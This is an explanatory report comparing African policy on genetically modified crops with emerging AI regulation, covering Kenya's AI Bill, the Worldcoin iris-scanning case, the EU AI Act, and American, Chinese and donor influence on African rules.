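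A crop's popularity with early adopters is weak evidence of how well it will work for other farmers, because the first to try a new seed tend to have more land, money or skill. A better test gives the seed to farmers chosen at random and compares results on their own fields with those of farmers who didn't receive it. Economists have run this kind of test on Bt cowpea in two of Nigeria's main cowpea-growing states.

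### Do projections exaggerate the gains on poor farms?

The development scholars Matthew Schnurr and Brian Dowd-Uribe think most projections of the crops' benefits are exaggerated. According to the campaign site GMWatch, they argue that many of the claimed benefits rest on false assumptions. They would start with the whole farm, including its soil, labour, other crops and the cash available at planting time, and ask whether the new seed fits, an approach called farming systems research.

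Their objection has force because researchers weed trial plots on time, usually fertilise them, and sometimes release insects onto them to test the plants' resistance. A Bt gene therefore saves more crop in a trial than it would on a farm where the soil is poor and the pests come only in some years.

The Ugandan banana study illustrates the problem, even with its fairly cautious assumption that at most half of growers would adopt the GM plant. Farmers mostly get banana suckers free from each other, but planting a hectare of the GM variety would cost about US$817, slightly more than a hectare of conventional bananas earns in a year. The study spread that cost over 30 years at 10 per cent interest, but a grower without access to credit would have to pay it all at once.

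The study also appears to contain an arithmetical error. It values the conventional harvest at less than the output multiplied by the price, which makes the GM harvest look 26 per cent more valuable when the assumed gain in yield is only 20 per cent. Correcting this reduces the reversible benefit by between a fifth and a quarter. As published, the GM banana raises the return on an hour of family labour by 6 per cent. After the correction, the return hardly changes, because the bigger harvest also takes more work. A family with spare land but little labour might reasonably decide not to grow it.

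Other projections are much less careful. Ashenews reports that Bt cotton should raise Kenyan yields from 572 to 2,500 kilograms a hectare. A gene that protects cotton from bollworms can't quadruple the harvest on fields that also lack water and fertiliser. Kovak and colleagues, who want Kenya to grow the crop, calculate that if the country had already grown it for eight years, the 2023 national harvest would have been only 650 tonnes larger.

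Dowd-Uribe and the sociologist Jessie Luna go further, arguing that even the measured results in Burkina Faso were unreliable, because the researchers who produced them had close ties to Monsanto and its local partners, and because the comparisons did not properly account for differences between farmers. If they are right, the estimated yield gain of a fifth is too high, and the companies gave up less by withdrawing than it seemed.

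Supporters reply that the wider evidence comes from many countries around the world. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, while reducing pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in developing countries than in rich ones. Supporters can add that farmers can stop buying seed that disappoints them, so a poor crop should disappear without a ban.

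This reply has merit, but the average draws heavily on cotton in India and China and on farms in the Americas. By 2016 economists had published about 72 assessments of GM crops in Africa, many of them about maize and cotton in South Africa. Farmers who stop buying the seed must still repay any loan they took out for the first season. Higher yields can also leave farmers worse off as a group if the larger harvest pushes prices down. One of the studies behind the 2017 paper puts the effect on West African cowpea growers between a loss of US$61 million and a gain of US$186 million a year, though consumers might benefit from the lower prices.

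The critics are right that a projection for a poor district deserves little trust until someone has tested the crop there on ordinary farms, but they have not shown that the gains are usually zero. The two camps also overlap. Kikulwe, who led the banana study, co-wrote *Socio-economic assessment and genetically engineered crops in Africa* (Dowd-Uribe, Blundo-Canto and colleagues, 2024), which asks whether such assessments are building knowledge that helps development.

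### How safe have approved GM crops been?

People have eaten approved GM crops since the mid-1990s, with no confirmed case of illness caused by the genetic modification. Genetic Literacy Project's *Anti-GMO activists persist in their fear tactics targeting the African public* (2021) quotes a statement by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that food from GM crops is no riskier than the same food from conventionally bred crops. The statement cites the same conclusion from the World Health Organization, the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society, among others. The article is an opinion piece by a supporter of GM crops, but the scientific bodies' position is not in serious doubt.

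In 2016 the US National Academies compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten GM food for 20 years, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little. They found no pattern that suggested GM food was causing disease. Comparing whole populations can miss a small effect, or one limited to people with an unusual allergy. North Americans also eat much of their GM maize as processed ingredients or as meat from animals fed on it, whereas many southern Africans eat maize meal every day. South Africa had approved GM white maize only in 2001, so Zambia's government had some reason to raise this difference in 2002. South Africans have now eaten GM white maize for more than two decades without confirmed harm, though nobody has followed their health closely enough to rule out a small effect.

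Bt maize may be safer to eat than conventional maize in one respect. Moulds enter the grain through holes that insects make, and some of these moulds produce poisons, including fumonisins, which researchers have linked to cancer of the oesophagus. Insects make fewer holes in Bt maize, so it generally contains less poison. This matters most to families who store and eat their own harvest, because no one tests it.

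The environmental record is more mixed. Bt crops have reduced insecticide spraying in many places, but stem borers in South Africa became resistant to the first Bt maize, and weeds in several countries became resistant to glyphosate after farmers relied on it too heavily. These problems have cost farmers money and led some to return to older chemicals. The risk of gene flow varies by crop. Uganda's cooking bananas are sterile and produce almost no seed, so a modified gene can hardly spread from them. Cowpea, however, has wild relatives across West Africa, and pollen can occasionally carry the Bt gene to them.

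## What AI rules are African governments writing, and could they enforce them?

Most of the AI documents that African governments have adopted are not legally binding. Mauritius issued the continent's first national AI strategy in 2018, and more than a dozen states have since adopted AI policies, according to *AI Regulation in Africa* (allAfrica, 2026), by the technology-law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u. A government can promise a law or a regulator in a strategy, but it cannot use the strategy to stop a company from selling a product. Some governments never set up or funded the institutions that were supposed to carry out their strategies.

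The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which ministers from its member states endorsed in July 2024, is also only advice. It encourages governments to use AI for development, invest in skills and infrastructure, and guard against harm. Unlike the Union's Model Law on biosafety, it contains no statute for governments to copy, so they have to write their own.

The table sets these AI documents beside each country's data protection statute, which is already law.

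| Country | AI document | Status in 2026 | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill | In the Senate; committee advises against proceeding | 2019 |
| Ethiopia | Draft AI law | Tabled by June | 2024 |
| Morocco | Draft law on AI, data and digital identity | In preparation in June | 2009 |
| Nigeria | Several bills | Under consideration in June | 2023 |
| Egypt | Guidelines on responsible AI | Not binding; law under consideration in June | 2020 |
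| South Africa | Draft national AI policy | Withdrawn in April | 2013 |

Ethiopia's draft law, like Kenya's, is risk-tiered. In June 2026, Yilma and Mutung'u described Morocco and Nigeria as still considering legislation.

South Africa published a draft AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April, according to *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (Whitehead, 2026). The draft's reference list reportedly cited academic articles that did not exist, apparently because someone had used an AI tool without checking its output. South Africans lost no legal protection, because the draft was not binding. But if the ministry failed to catch these errors, it would probably also struggle to check a company's safety tests.

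### The law already in force

Kenya has regulated AI mainly through its Data Protection Act of 2019, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, proposing a formal framework* (2026). Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) confirms that Kenya has no dedicated AI law in force. Under the Act, organisations that handle personal data must register with the Data Protection Commissioner and have a lawful basis for using the data, such as consent. They must assess the risks of sensitive projects beforehand, and they may send data abroad only if it will be adequately protected there. People affected by significant automated decisions can ask for a human to intervene.

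Several of these duties apply before anyone has shown harm, so Kenya already has a precautionary rule for AI that uses personal data. The Act is much less useful against other dangers, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's bill would go further by making it a crime to use someone's face or voice in AI-generated content without explicit consent if the content is likely to cause harm, misinformation or defamation. iAfrica connects the bill to fears about deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) in future elections.

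Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) sets out the four tiers into which a new AI Commissioner would sort systems.

| Tier | Description | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Severe threats | Prohibited, unless regulations make an exception |
| High risk | Critical sectors, including health, education, agriculture, finance, security and employment | Assessments before use, human oversight, records, entry in a public register |
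| Limited risk | Moderate risks | Disclosure of what the system does and how automated it is |
| Minimal risk | Negligible risks | The same disclosure |

The ban on the top tier is the most precautionary part of the bill, but the bill does not say which systems belong in that tier. The minister for information and communications would decide that later, on the Commissioner's recommendation, and the law would ban nothing until then.

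The high-risk tier is also vague. One clause defines it by the size of the risk and another by the sector, so the same duties could apply to a chatbot that advises farmers on planting dates and to software that diagnoses cancer. The law firm Oraro, which welcomes much of the bill, wants Parliament to define each tier and give examples.

The bill does not require prior approval for high-risk systems. A bank that wanted to use AI to score borrowers would itself assess the system's risks and effects on human rights, and could then start using it. The Commissioner would review these assessments only for public-sector systems. These rules are much milder than Kenya's procedure for GM crops, in which the developer must wait for a regulator's decision.

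Press reports have made the bill look stricter than it is. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* (2026) quoted a clause requiring a commission's approval and reported prison terms of up to three years. The text Oraro analysed has no such clause and a maximum prison term of two years, so TechCabal may have used a different draft.

One of the high-risk duties may be impossible to carry out. Anyone who provides or deploys a high-risk system must keep records of its training datasets for at least five years. A Kenyan hospital that builds a service on an American company's model does not have those datasets, and the company may refuse to describe them. Ethiopia's first biosafety law had the same defect because it made a permit depend on a guarantee from a foreign official. Parliament could fix this by putting the duty only on whoever trained the model, but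 a Kenyan regulator would then have to enforce it abroad.

The maximum fine for the more serious offences, such as using a banned system or skipping a risk assessment, is 5 million shillings (about US$38,000), and a court could add a prison sentence. Directors who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty. A fine of that size could close a small Nairobi company but would have little effect on a multinational. Fines based on turnover would affect companies more evenly. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) describes such fines as part of the bill, but they do not appear in Parliament's digest.

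The drafting is careless in places. In Oraro's text, the offences are in clause 35, but the penalties refer to section 34. The bill punishes failure to carry out a workforce assessment "under section 32", though that duty is in clause 33. A clause on the new office's budget mentions the "Data Commissioner", who runs a different office, which suggests that the drafters copied it from the data protection law. A prosecutor could not rely on the penalties as they stand, though senators could correct these errors quickly.

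### The proposed regulator

The AI Commissioner would run an independent office with power to enter premises, inspect systems, demand records and impose fines. The Public Service Commission would shortlist three candidates, and the president would choose one with Parliament's approval. The president could remove the Commissioner for incompetence on a minister's recommendation, after the Public Service Commission had investigated. That could make a Commissioner reluctant to challenge the government's use of AI.

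Besides enforcing the law, the office would have to classify AI systems, audit them, investigate complaints, write ethical guidelines, run supervised trials for new products and teach the public about AI in every county. The National Assembly, grants and donations would fund it. A state commission would advise on salaries, and public pay scales may not attract engineers whom AI companies also want to hire.

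Oraro warns that the work of the AI Commissioner's office would overlap with that of the Data Protection Commissioner and the cybercrime agencies. The bill would partly address this by letting the AI Commissioner delegate powers to an existing regulator. Kenya could use that provision to build up the data protection office instead of dividing scarce staff between two bodies.

### The committee's advice to wait

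The Senate's technology committee was due to report on the bill by 2 May 2026. In October, Ngugi reported that the committee had rejected it because heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of a young market. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the committee has since advised the Senate not to proceed until Kenya has a national AI policy. The full Senate still has the final say. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on the parliamentary tracking site Mzalendo, shows a first reading but no vote.

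Kenya already has an AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, and officials have been drafting the policy. Bowmans, another law firm, also questions whether the bill has come too soon, citing regulatory overreach and legal uncertainty. A policy could help by settling which agency should be in charge and which uses of AI worry the government most. But unless the government commits to a date, waiting for a policy could postpone the law indefinitely, much as Kenya's ban on GM food was supposed to last only until a review but continued after it.

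### How Kenya stopped Worldcoin

Kenya has already halted one controversial digital product, Worldcoin, without having an AI law. The project, co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives them a digital credential to prove that they are human. It paid Kenyans who signed up about 7,000 shillings (US$50) in cryptocurrency. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 350,000 Kenyans had joined by August 2023.

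More than a year earlier, on 23 June 2022, the Data Protection Commissioner had directed the companies behind the project to restrict their data processing for 60 days or until they showed a lawful basis for it, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The companies replied that they would carry on. Yet in April 2023 the same office registered one of them, Tools for Humanity Corporation, as a data controller (JURIST, *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations*, 2023), so registration evidently involved little checking.

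The interior ministry finally stopped the scanning on 2 August 2023. According to The EastAfrican's *Kenya suspends Worldcoin data collection programme amid safety concerns* (2023), the suspension was to last until state agencies could "certify the absence of any risks to the general public whatsoever". No agency could honestly certify that about any product, so the requirement was useless as a condition for ending the suspension. Twelve days later a High Court judge barred the companies from collecting more data or using what they had (Kenya Law, 2024). In September the Commissioner cancelled the registrations and, according to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, found two of the companies liable for breaching people's right to privacy.

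Five civil society groups, including the Katiba Institute, had also gone to court. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that the companies had broken the law by failing to assess the risks properly, sending scans abroad without authorisation, and using the Orb without the approval Kenya requires for communications equipment. She also held that people had not consented freely, because the companies had lured poor Kenyans with tokens.

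Aburili ordered the companies to destroy the scans within seven days, under the Commissioner's supervision. She also prohibited them from collecting more without an adequate risk assessment or in exchange for cryptocurrency, and required three of them to register first. A company can meet these conditions, and a regulator can check whether it has. These conditions protect the public better than the interior ministry's demand for no risk at all, because they address what the companies had done wrong.

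The judgment also makes it easier to sue foreign technology companies. The companies in this case, based in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, argued that they should have received the court papers abroad. Aburili accepted delivery to their agents in Kenya, noting that their lawyers had taken part in the case without complaint. She also let the civil society groups sue on behalf of people whose eyes the companies had scanned. Under the Data Protection Act, only those people could have complained to the Commissioner.

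Kenya stopped the scanning, but slowly. The companies defied the Commissioner for more than thirteen months before the ministry stepped in, and the final ruling took another 21 months. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the Commissioner confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the court set its seven-day deadline. Any regulator would also find it difficult to be sure that no copy survives on a server abroad.

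Worldcoin was unusually easy to find because it needed Orbs, scanning sites and local staff, all of which the government could locate and shut down. A company that offers a chatbot over the internet may have none of these in Kenya. Officials would then have to act against local businesses that use the chatbot, or ask network operators to block it.

Kenyan judges have been quicker to stop a single automated system than a whole category of AI. On 12 March 2026 the High Court suspended an automated system for issuing traffic fines, two days after campaigners filed a petition, according to JURIST's *High Court suspends automated traffic fines system, testing due process rights*. A month earlier, other petitioners had asked the court to halt all high-risk AI in the country. Citizen Digital's *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya* reports that Justice Edward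 Muriithi refused to do so before hearing the other side, because the order would have been so broad. He set a hearing for 19 February, the same day the AI bill was published.

### Staff, computers and access to models

Kenya's data protection office is stronger than many on the continent. Yilma and Mutung'u report that many African countries have passed data protection laws without setting up an authority to enforce them, and that authorities elsewhere lack the resources to do so. An AI regulator would compete with data protection authorities for public money and the few available specialists, as biosafety agencies have competed with other parts of government.

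Much of the enforcement work needs no special equipment. An official can check whether a bank assessed its credit-scoring system, read the assessment, and compare how often the system refuses men and women with similar incomes. This takes a lawyer, a statistician and the legal power to demand the bank's records. A regulator with a dozen competent people could do this for the largest lenders, but not for every school, clinic and farm service that the bill might classify as high-risk.

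Testing the underlying models is harder, but it takes far less computing power than training them, and a regulator can rent what it needs. Africa itself has little of the specialised computing power that AI development requires. In 2025 Cassava Technologies announced plans to install about 12,000 advanced chips across five African countries, while the largest American data centres use hundreds of thousands.

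Access is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Anyone can pay to query a frontier model that is on sale, which is enough to test whether it gives bad medical advice in Kiswahili. But a regulator needs the developer's cooperation to examine a model before release or with its safeguards switched off. The bill would let the AI Commissioner demand information from providers, but a company with no staff or assets in Kenya could ignore the demand unless it feared losing Kenyan customers.

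Kenya has one route to such expertise that other African states lack. In November 2024 it became a founding member, and the only African one, of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which governments share methods for testing advanced models. In 2025 it took part in a joint exercise that tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Anyone could download both models, so the testers did not need special access.

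Exercises like this suit a country with few engineers, because Kenya can contribute fluent speakers whom richer members do not have. They also address a local problem, which Yilma and Mutung'u note, that AI systems for moderating online content work poorly in African languages. However, membership does not oblige companies to show Kenya their unreleased models, and Kenya would still need permanent staff to act on the test results.

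### Is it too early to legislate?

Yilma and Mutung'u agree that Africa needs AI legislation, but they criticize governments for adding new digital laws while leaving the old ones largely unenforced. They also object to governments copying the European Union's approach, which relies on well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. They want governments to ask first how companies and public agencies are using AI, who controls the data, and who suffers when a system makes a mistake.

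The Worldcoin case complicates both objections. Yilma and Mutung'u note that Africa's first data protection laws drew directly on European ones, and they suspect that this is why enforcement has been poor. Yet Kenya's Data Protection Act got the iris scans deleted, and Aburili's judgment draws on two rulings by the European Union's top court. A borrowed rule can work if it is clear and someone is willing to go to court over it. The case supports their first objection better, because the companies ignored the regulator even though the Act had been in force for years.

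Small developers have a more immediate complaint. The Standard's *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* warns that local projects could face rules meant for billion-dollar companies. Ngugi makes a similar point about Kenyan start-ups, many of which adapt free software for farming, health or lending and have no compliance staff. This is a good reason to exempt small, low-risk projects and shorten the list of high-risk sectors, but a weaker reason to have no law, since even a small company's bad credit-scoring system can hurt borrowers.

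Supporters of immediate binding rules argue that waiting is dangerous. According to Nation, the petitioners in the February case told the court that the lack of a framework threatened people's rights as AI spread through government services, banks, policing, hospitals and elections. The Standard's *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* argues that when AI makes decisions, "responsibility cannot be automated away". If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a loan, they need a person or company to hold responsible, and a national policy would not provide one.

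The Data Protection Act already gives that borrower some help, including the right to contest the decision. The bill would add duties to look for bias and disclose it, a public register of high-risk systems, and specific offences for harmful deepfakes. None of these requires a regulator that can test frontier models. Kenya could pass them as a shorter law that applies first to the systems public bodies use, because the government can find out what its own ministries have bought and refuse to pay a supplier that will not produce a risk assessment.

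## Who outside Africa is shaping its AI rules?

Foreign advisers helped to write several of Africa's national AI strategies. Rwanda's ICT ministry and utilities regulator prepared the country's National AI Policy, which the cabinet approved in 2023, with GIZ (Germany's development agency) and The Future Society (a non-profit that advises governments on AI). GIZ and The Future Society also helped Ghana's communications ministry with its strategy for 2023 to 2033, as did Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments.

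UNEP's biosafety toolkit worked in much the same way, and many countries ended up with laws that share a common design. But the AI strategies are not laws, and the advice does not seem to have made governments more cautious. Yilma and Wodajo, two legal scholars, write that African AI policies have put much emphasis on AI's opportunities, and that policymakers are only now turning to its risks.

UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, offers governments a standard assessment of how ready they are for AI. A national team answers a long questionnaire about laws, skills and infrastructure, and the resulting report recommends policies. The method follows a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. Governments don't have to act on the assessment, whereas UNEP's projects were supposed to end in draft legislation.

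Common templates save work but can fit badly. Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues complain in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* that many governance measures are emerging without anyone considering whether they are feasible or suit local conditions. They want governments to learn more deliberately from existing policies before adding new ones.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, appears to be the model for the risk-tiered bills in Kenya and Ethiopia. The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for.

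| Tier | Examples | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; collecting faces from the internet to build a recognition database | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | February 2025 |
| High risk | Software for hiring, credit scoring or border control | Risk management, records, human oversight and an assessment before sale | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices |
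| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be told that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 for most duties |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties | — |

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025 their developers have had to document how the models work, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents.

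The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. An African parliament that copied this part of the Act today would impose duties that European companies do not yet have to meet, before anyone in Europe knows how well they work. Opponents of such bills can also easily point out that even the EU, which has far more regulators, wanted more time.

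The EU's AI Act can spread without lobbying from Brussels because policy papers compare it favourably with the alternatives. The International Institute of Communications' *Responsible AI is a Strategic Imperative for Africa*, for instance, describes the American approach of leaving AI to separate agencies and states as "fragmented" and Europe's as more structured. The Act also offers a complete text to drafters in small ministries who need one.

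European data protection law influences African rules more directly. Companies may send Europeans' personal data abroad only if the receiving country protects it adequately or the recipient accepts special safeguards, usually in a contract. Transfers are much easier if the European Commission has formally found a country's protection adequate, and in May 2024 it opened talks with Kenya about such a finding. Kenyan outsourcing firms that handle European customers' records therefore have a commercial reason to want a credible Kenyan data protection authority. This is the closest parallel in AI policy to the supermarket contracts that worried African vegetable exporters, though here the foreign buyer's demand strengthens a regulator instead of keeping a technology out.

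The AI Act applies to African developers only if they sell in Europe or if customers use their systems' output there. A lender in Nairobi that scores Kenyan borrowers has no duties under it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models affect Africa more widely, because a company that tests a model to satisfy European officials will usually sell the same model in Africa. African users may benefit from those tests, but their governments had no say in what the tests cover.

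European money mostly supports business. *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that African AI developers signed seven partnerships with Italian and other European companies in June 2026. The partnerships are part of the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which the G7 has endorsed. A developer with an Italian partner will probably build its product to European standards from the start, whatever its own parliament decides.

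### The American export programme

The United States wants other countries to buy American AI. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a presidential order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, and on 1 April 2026 the Commerce Department gave groups of companies until 30 June to propose complete packages for sale abroad. The department received 78 applications. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) says a package includes hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular sectors. An approved package may get federal financing, faster export licences and "priority government advocacy".

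The last of these matters most for regulation. The US Department of Commerce calls the approved packages a "menu" that American officials will offer to foreign buyers. An ambassador promoting a package to a health ministry has an interest in the rules that the package must satisfy. CCIA (2025), a technology industry lobby, urged the programme to help American firms address "regulatory barriers" abroad, and to favour emerging markets in Africa and the Americas that show a commitment to addressing them. The programme has not published any such condition for African buyers.

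The United States has been slow to organise its influence in Africa. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, says the United States and Africa do not yet have a structured AI partnership, and warns that Washington could lose influence in Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. No American trade agreement appears to limit how an African state may regulate AI.

According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), the American government has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease digital rules that large American companies oppose. African governments are exposed to this kind of pressure even though their AI industries are small. Many African goods enter the United States duty-free under the African Growth and Opportunity Act, and a country's eligibility depends partly on removing barriers to American trade and investment.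 Kenya, for example, has few AI products but sells clothing to American shops, so a trade threat over AI rules could hurt its garment workers.

### The Carolina Principles

The United States also used its 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to promote lighter regulation. On 2 September, ministers meeting in North Carolina endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). They agreed to apply existing sector rules to new technologies where appropriate, to write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address, and to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption".

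The principles are not binding, and they leave more room for regulation than the news coverage suggested. They contain no clause calling on governments to avoid creating new AI regulators, although The Star reported that they did. Kenya could set up its proposed AI Commissioner without contradicting the principles, provided the office filled gaps in the law instead of duplicating the work of the data protection authority.

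Considering the losses from delay is also reasonable in itself. But the principles list those losses as a factor without also listing the harm from approving something dangerous, although they mention risk management elsewhere. At the same meeting, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went much further. He advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone, which would rule out even the weak form of the precautionary principle.

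Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said every G20 member had endorsed the principles. South Africa could not object because the United States had barred it from the group's 2026 meetings, as EWN's *South Africa will 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025) reported. That left the African Union alone to represent the continent. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has the AU successfully taken Africa’s G20 baton from South Africa?* (2026) finds that the Union offered little resistance as the American presidency dropped most of Africa's economic priorities. The Union held a retreat in April to agree on a common position but does not seem to have published the result, so it is hard to tell what it wanted on AI.

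### Access that Washington can withdraw

American officials can cut off foreign access to American AI models, a form of leverage that seed exporters lacked. In June 2026, The Star reports, the United States temporarily stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to keep models capable of powerful cyber attacks from its adversaries. The restriction also affected close allies in Europe.

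In the GM dispute, the American government complained that African countries were refusing its products, whereas in this case it refused to supply them. A hospital or bank that depends on a model running in an American data centre can lose access overnight, but a farmer who has bought Bt maize seed keeps it whatever Washington decides. More than 1,000 African start-ups rely on foreign AI models, according to Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*. Their governments have reason to consider who controls access to these models before deciding how strictly to regulate the companies that provide them.

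### China's cables and free models

China's influence comes mainly through construction and finance. At a summit with African leaders in 2024, it pledged US$50 billion, the Carnegie Endowment reports, including a China–Africa centre for cooperation on digital technology and 20 digital infrastructure projects for Chinese firms. The pledge covers far more than AI, and the money may not all be delivered. But a network or data centre lasts for years, and officials who run one tend to adopt the supplier's technical standards and send their engineers to the supplier's training courses.

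Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. These models appeal to African developers because they cost nothing to license and nobody can switch them off. An African regulator can test such a model freely but cannot recall it once people have downloaded it. The model also comes with choices the Chinese company made, including which political subjects it avoids.

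China has its own proposals for governing AI worldwide. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it stressed every country's equal right to develop AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, to be based in Shanghai. Both proposals address African complaints about being left out, and China prefers to pursue such ideas at the United Nations, where 54 African states have votes. The proposals include little detail on how anyone would check a Chinese company's models. China also endorsed the Carolina Principles, so African governments do not face a simple choice between a permissive United States and a strict China.

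### Foundations and companies in Rwanda

The Gates Foundation, which funds Rwanda's GM crop programme, is also paying for AI there. According to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80*, Rwanda opened an AI Scaling Hub in October 2025 with more than US$15 million from the foundation to develop tools for health, education and farming. In January 2026 the foundation and OpenAI announced a US$50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 clinics in Africa, starting in Rwanda. The next month, Anthropic signed an agreement with the Rwandan government covering health, education and other public services.

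There is no sign that any of these donors asked for lenient rules in return. But a government can gain a stake in approval without such a request, as Rwanda's did when it multiplied GM planting material early. A health ministry whose nurses already use a chatbot is in a similar position, because an unfavourable safety review would disrupt its clinics.

Larger investments could have the same effect, if companies actually make them. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, announced a US$1 billion investment in Kenya that included a data centre. *America's AI Exports Program*, a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP, says a one-gigawatt data centre planned by the two companies has reportedly stalled, and cites it as a warning against building more than customers will use. A Kenyan senator who softened a bill to protect that project would have weakened the rules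 for little investment in return.

Foreign funders also pay for research on AI's dangers. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, is working with the University of Cape Town to set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre fund the hub. The centre's listed projects also include work funded by the Gates Foundation and a study of AI in Africa funded by Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta's funding does not make the study wrong, but few African institutes can afford to study AI without foreign grants, so funders influence which dangers they examine, much as donors influenced GM research.

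### Vodacom's case for phasing in the rules

Unlike Silicon Valley firms, telecom companies already have licences, offices and millions of customers in African countries. Vodacom, a South African company mostly owned by Britain's Vodafone, published a policy paper in October 2026 with Bowmans, the law firm that has questioned whether Kenya's AI bill is premature. *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent's realities* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the paper proposes principles such as transparency, human oversight and proportionality, and calls for African countries to agree on common terms and risk categories. Vodacom's head of external affairs, Ayman Essam, said that regulation should evolve alongside "institutional capacity".

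The advice suits Vodacom, which would spend less complying with one set of categories than with a dozen and would face fewer duties in the early phases. It is still partly good advice, because Ethiopia and Tanzania wrote biosafety rules that their institutions could not apply, and phasing might have prevented that. But a phased law needs to set dates for its later rules, since a government has little reason to hire inspectors for rules that do not yet exist.

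The paper's claim that AI could add US$1.5 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030 deserves less trust. It depends almost entirely on the assumption that the continent will capture 10 per cent of the global AI market, even though Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity.

### What foreign buyers can refuse

The table compares these channels with the closest ones in the record on GM crops.

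| Channel | AI | GM crops |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers and templates | German help with Rwanda's and Ghana's strategies | UNEP's toolkit; the African Union's Model Law |
| Paying for the technology | Gates Foundation money for Rwanda's AI hub | Gates Foundation money for Rwanda's GM crops |
| Trade pressure | American tariffs aimed at European digital rules | The American case against Europe at the WTO |
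| Foreign buyers' standards | European rules on personal data | Supermarkets' GM-free policies |
| Cutting off supply | The American block on Anthropic's models in June 2026 | No real counterpart |

The fear of losing export markets, in the fourth row, is a much weaker reason to restrict AI than to restrict genetically modified crops. African states export few AI products that a foreign market could refuse, and using AI in hospitals does not contaminate other exports such as coffee, so exporters' associations have no reason to demand that governments keep AI out.

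The main commercial pressure on African governments therefore favours adoption. A minister who wants to restrict AI cannot argue that doing so protects export earnings, as opponents of GM crops did, and must justify the restriction by the harm AI might do at home. That is harder politically, but it makes a restriction more likely to address a danger to Africans than the preferences of European consumers.

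### African attempts to set the agenda

African institutions have begun to coordinate, though most of their bodies can only advise. Smart Africa's board set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025. The council has limited independence because the board includes representatives of companies and development partners alongside 42 heads of state, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa launched the AI Leaders Collective with the Digital Impact Alliance, a non-profit that began with Western aid money (Africapreneurs, *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective*, 2026).

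The Africa Public Interest AI Council, which the press reported in October 2026, starts from citizens' concerns. Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, writes that it will advise governments on public participation, local languages, data ownership and AI's risks to democracy. Whitehead (2026), in *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*, links the council's work to Kenya's 2027 election, which suggests that its timing is deliberate. The council cannot make governments follow its advice. Campaigners against GM crops also lacked that power, and they succeeded mostly when a court or a president agreed with them.

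Public participation has been weak even in Africa's own institutions. The African Union held online consultations on its continental AI strategy for only six days in April 2024, and stopped taking written comments the day after. Shilongo, writing with two African civil society groups, objected that the urgency did not excuse the Union from consulting people properly. A timetable this short favors foreign advisers, because they have staff who can comment on a draft within a week.

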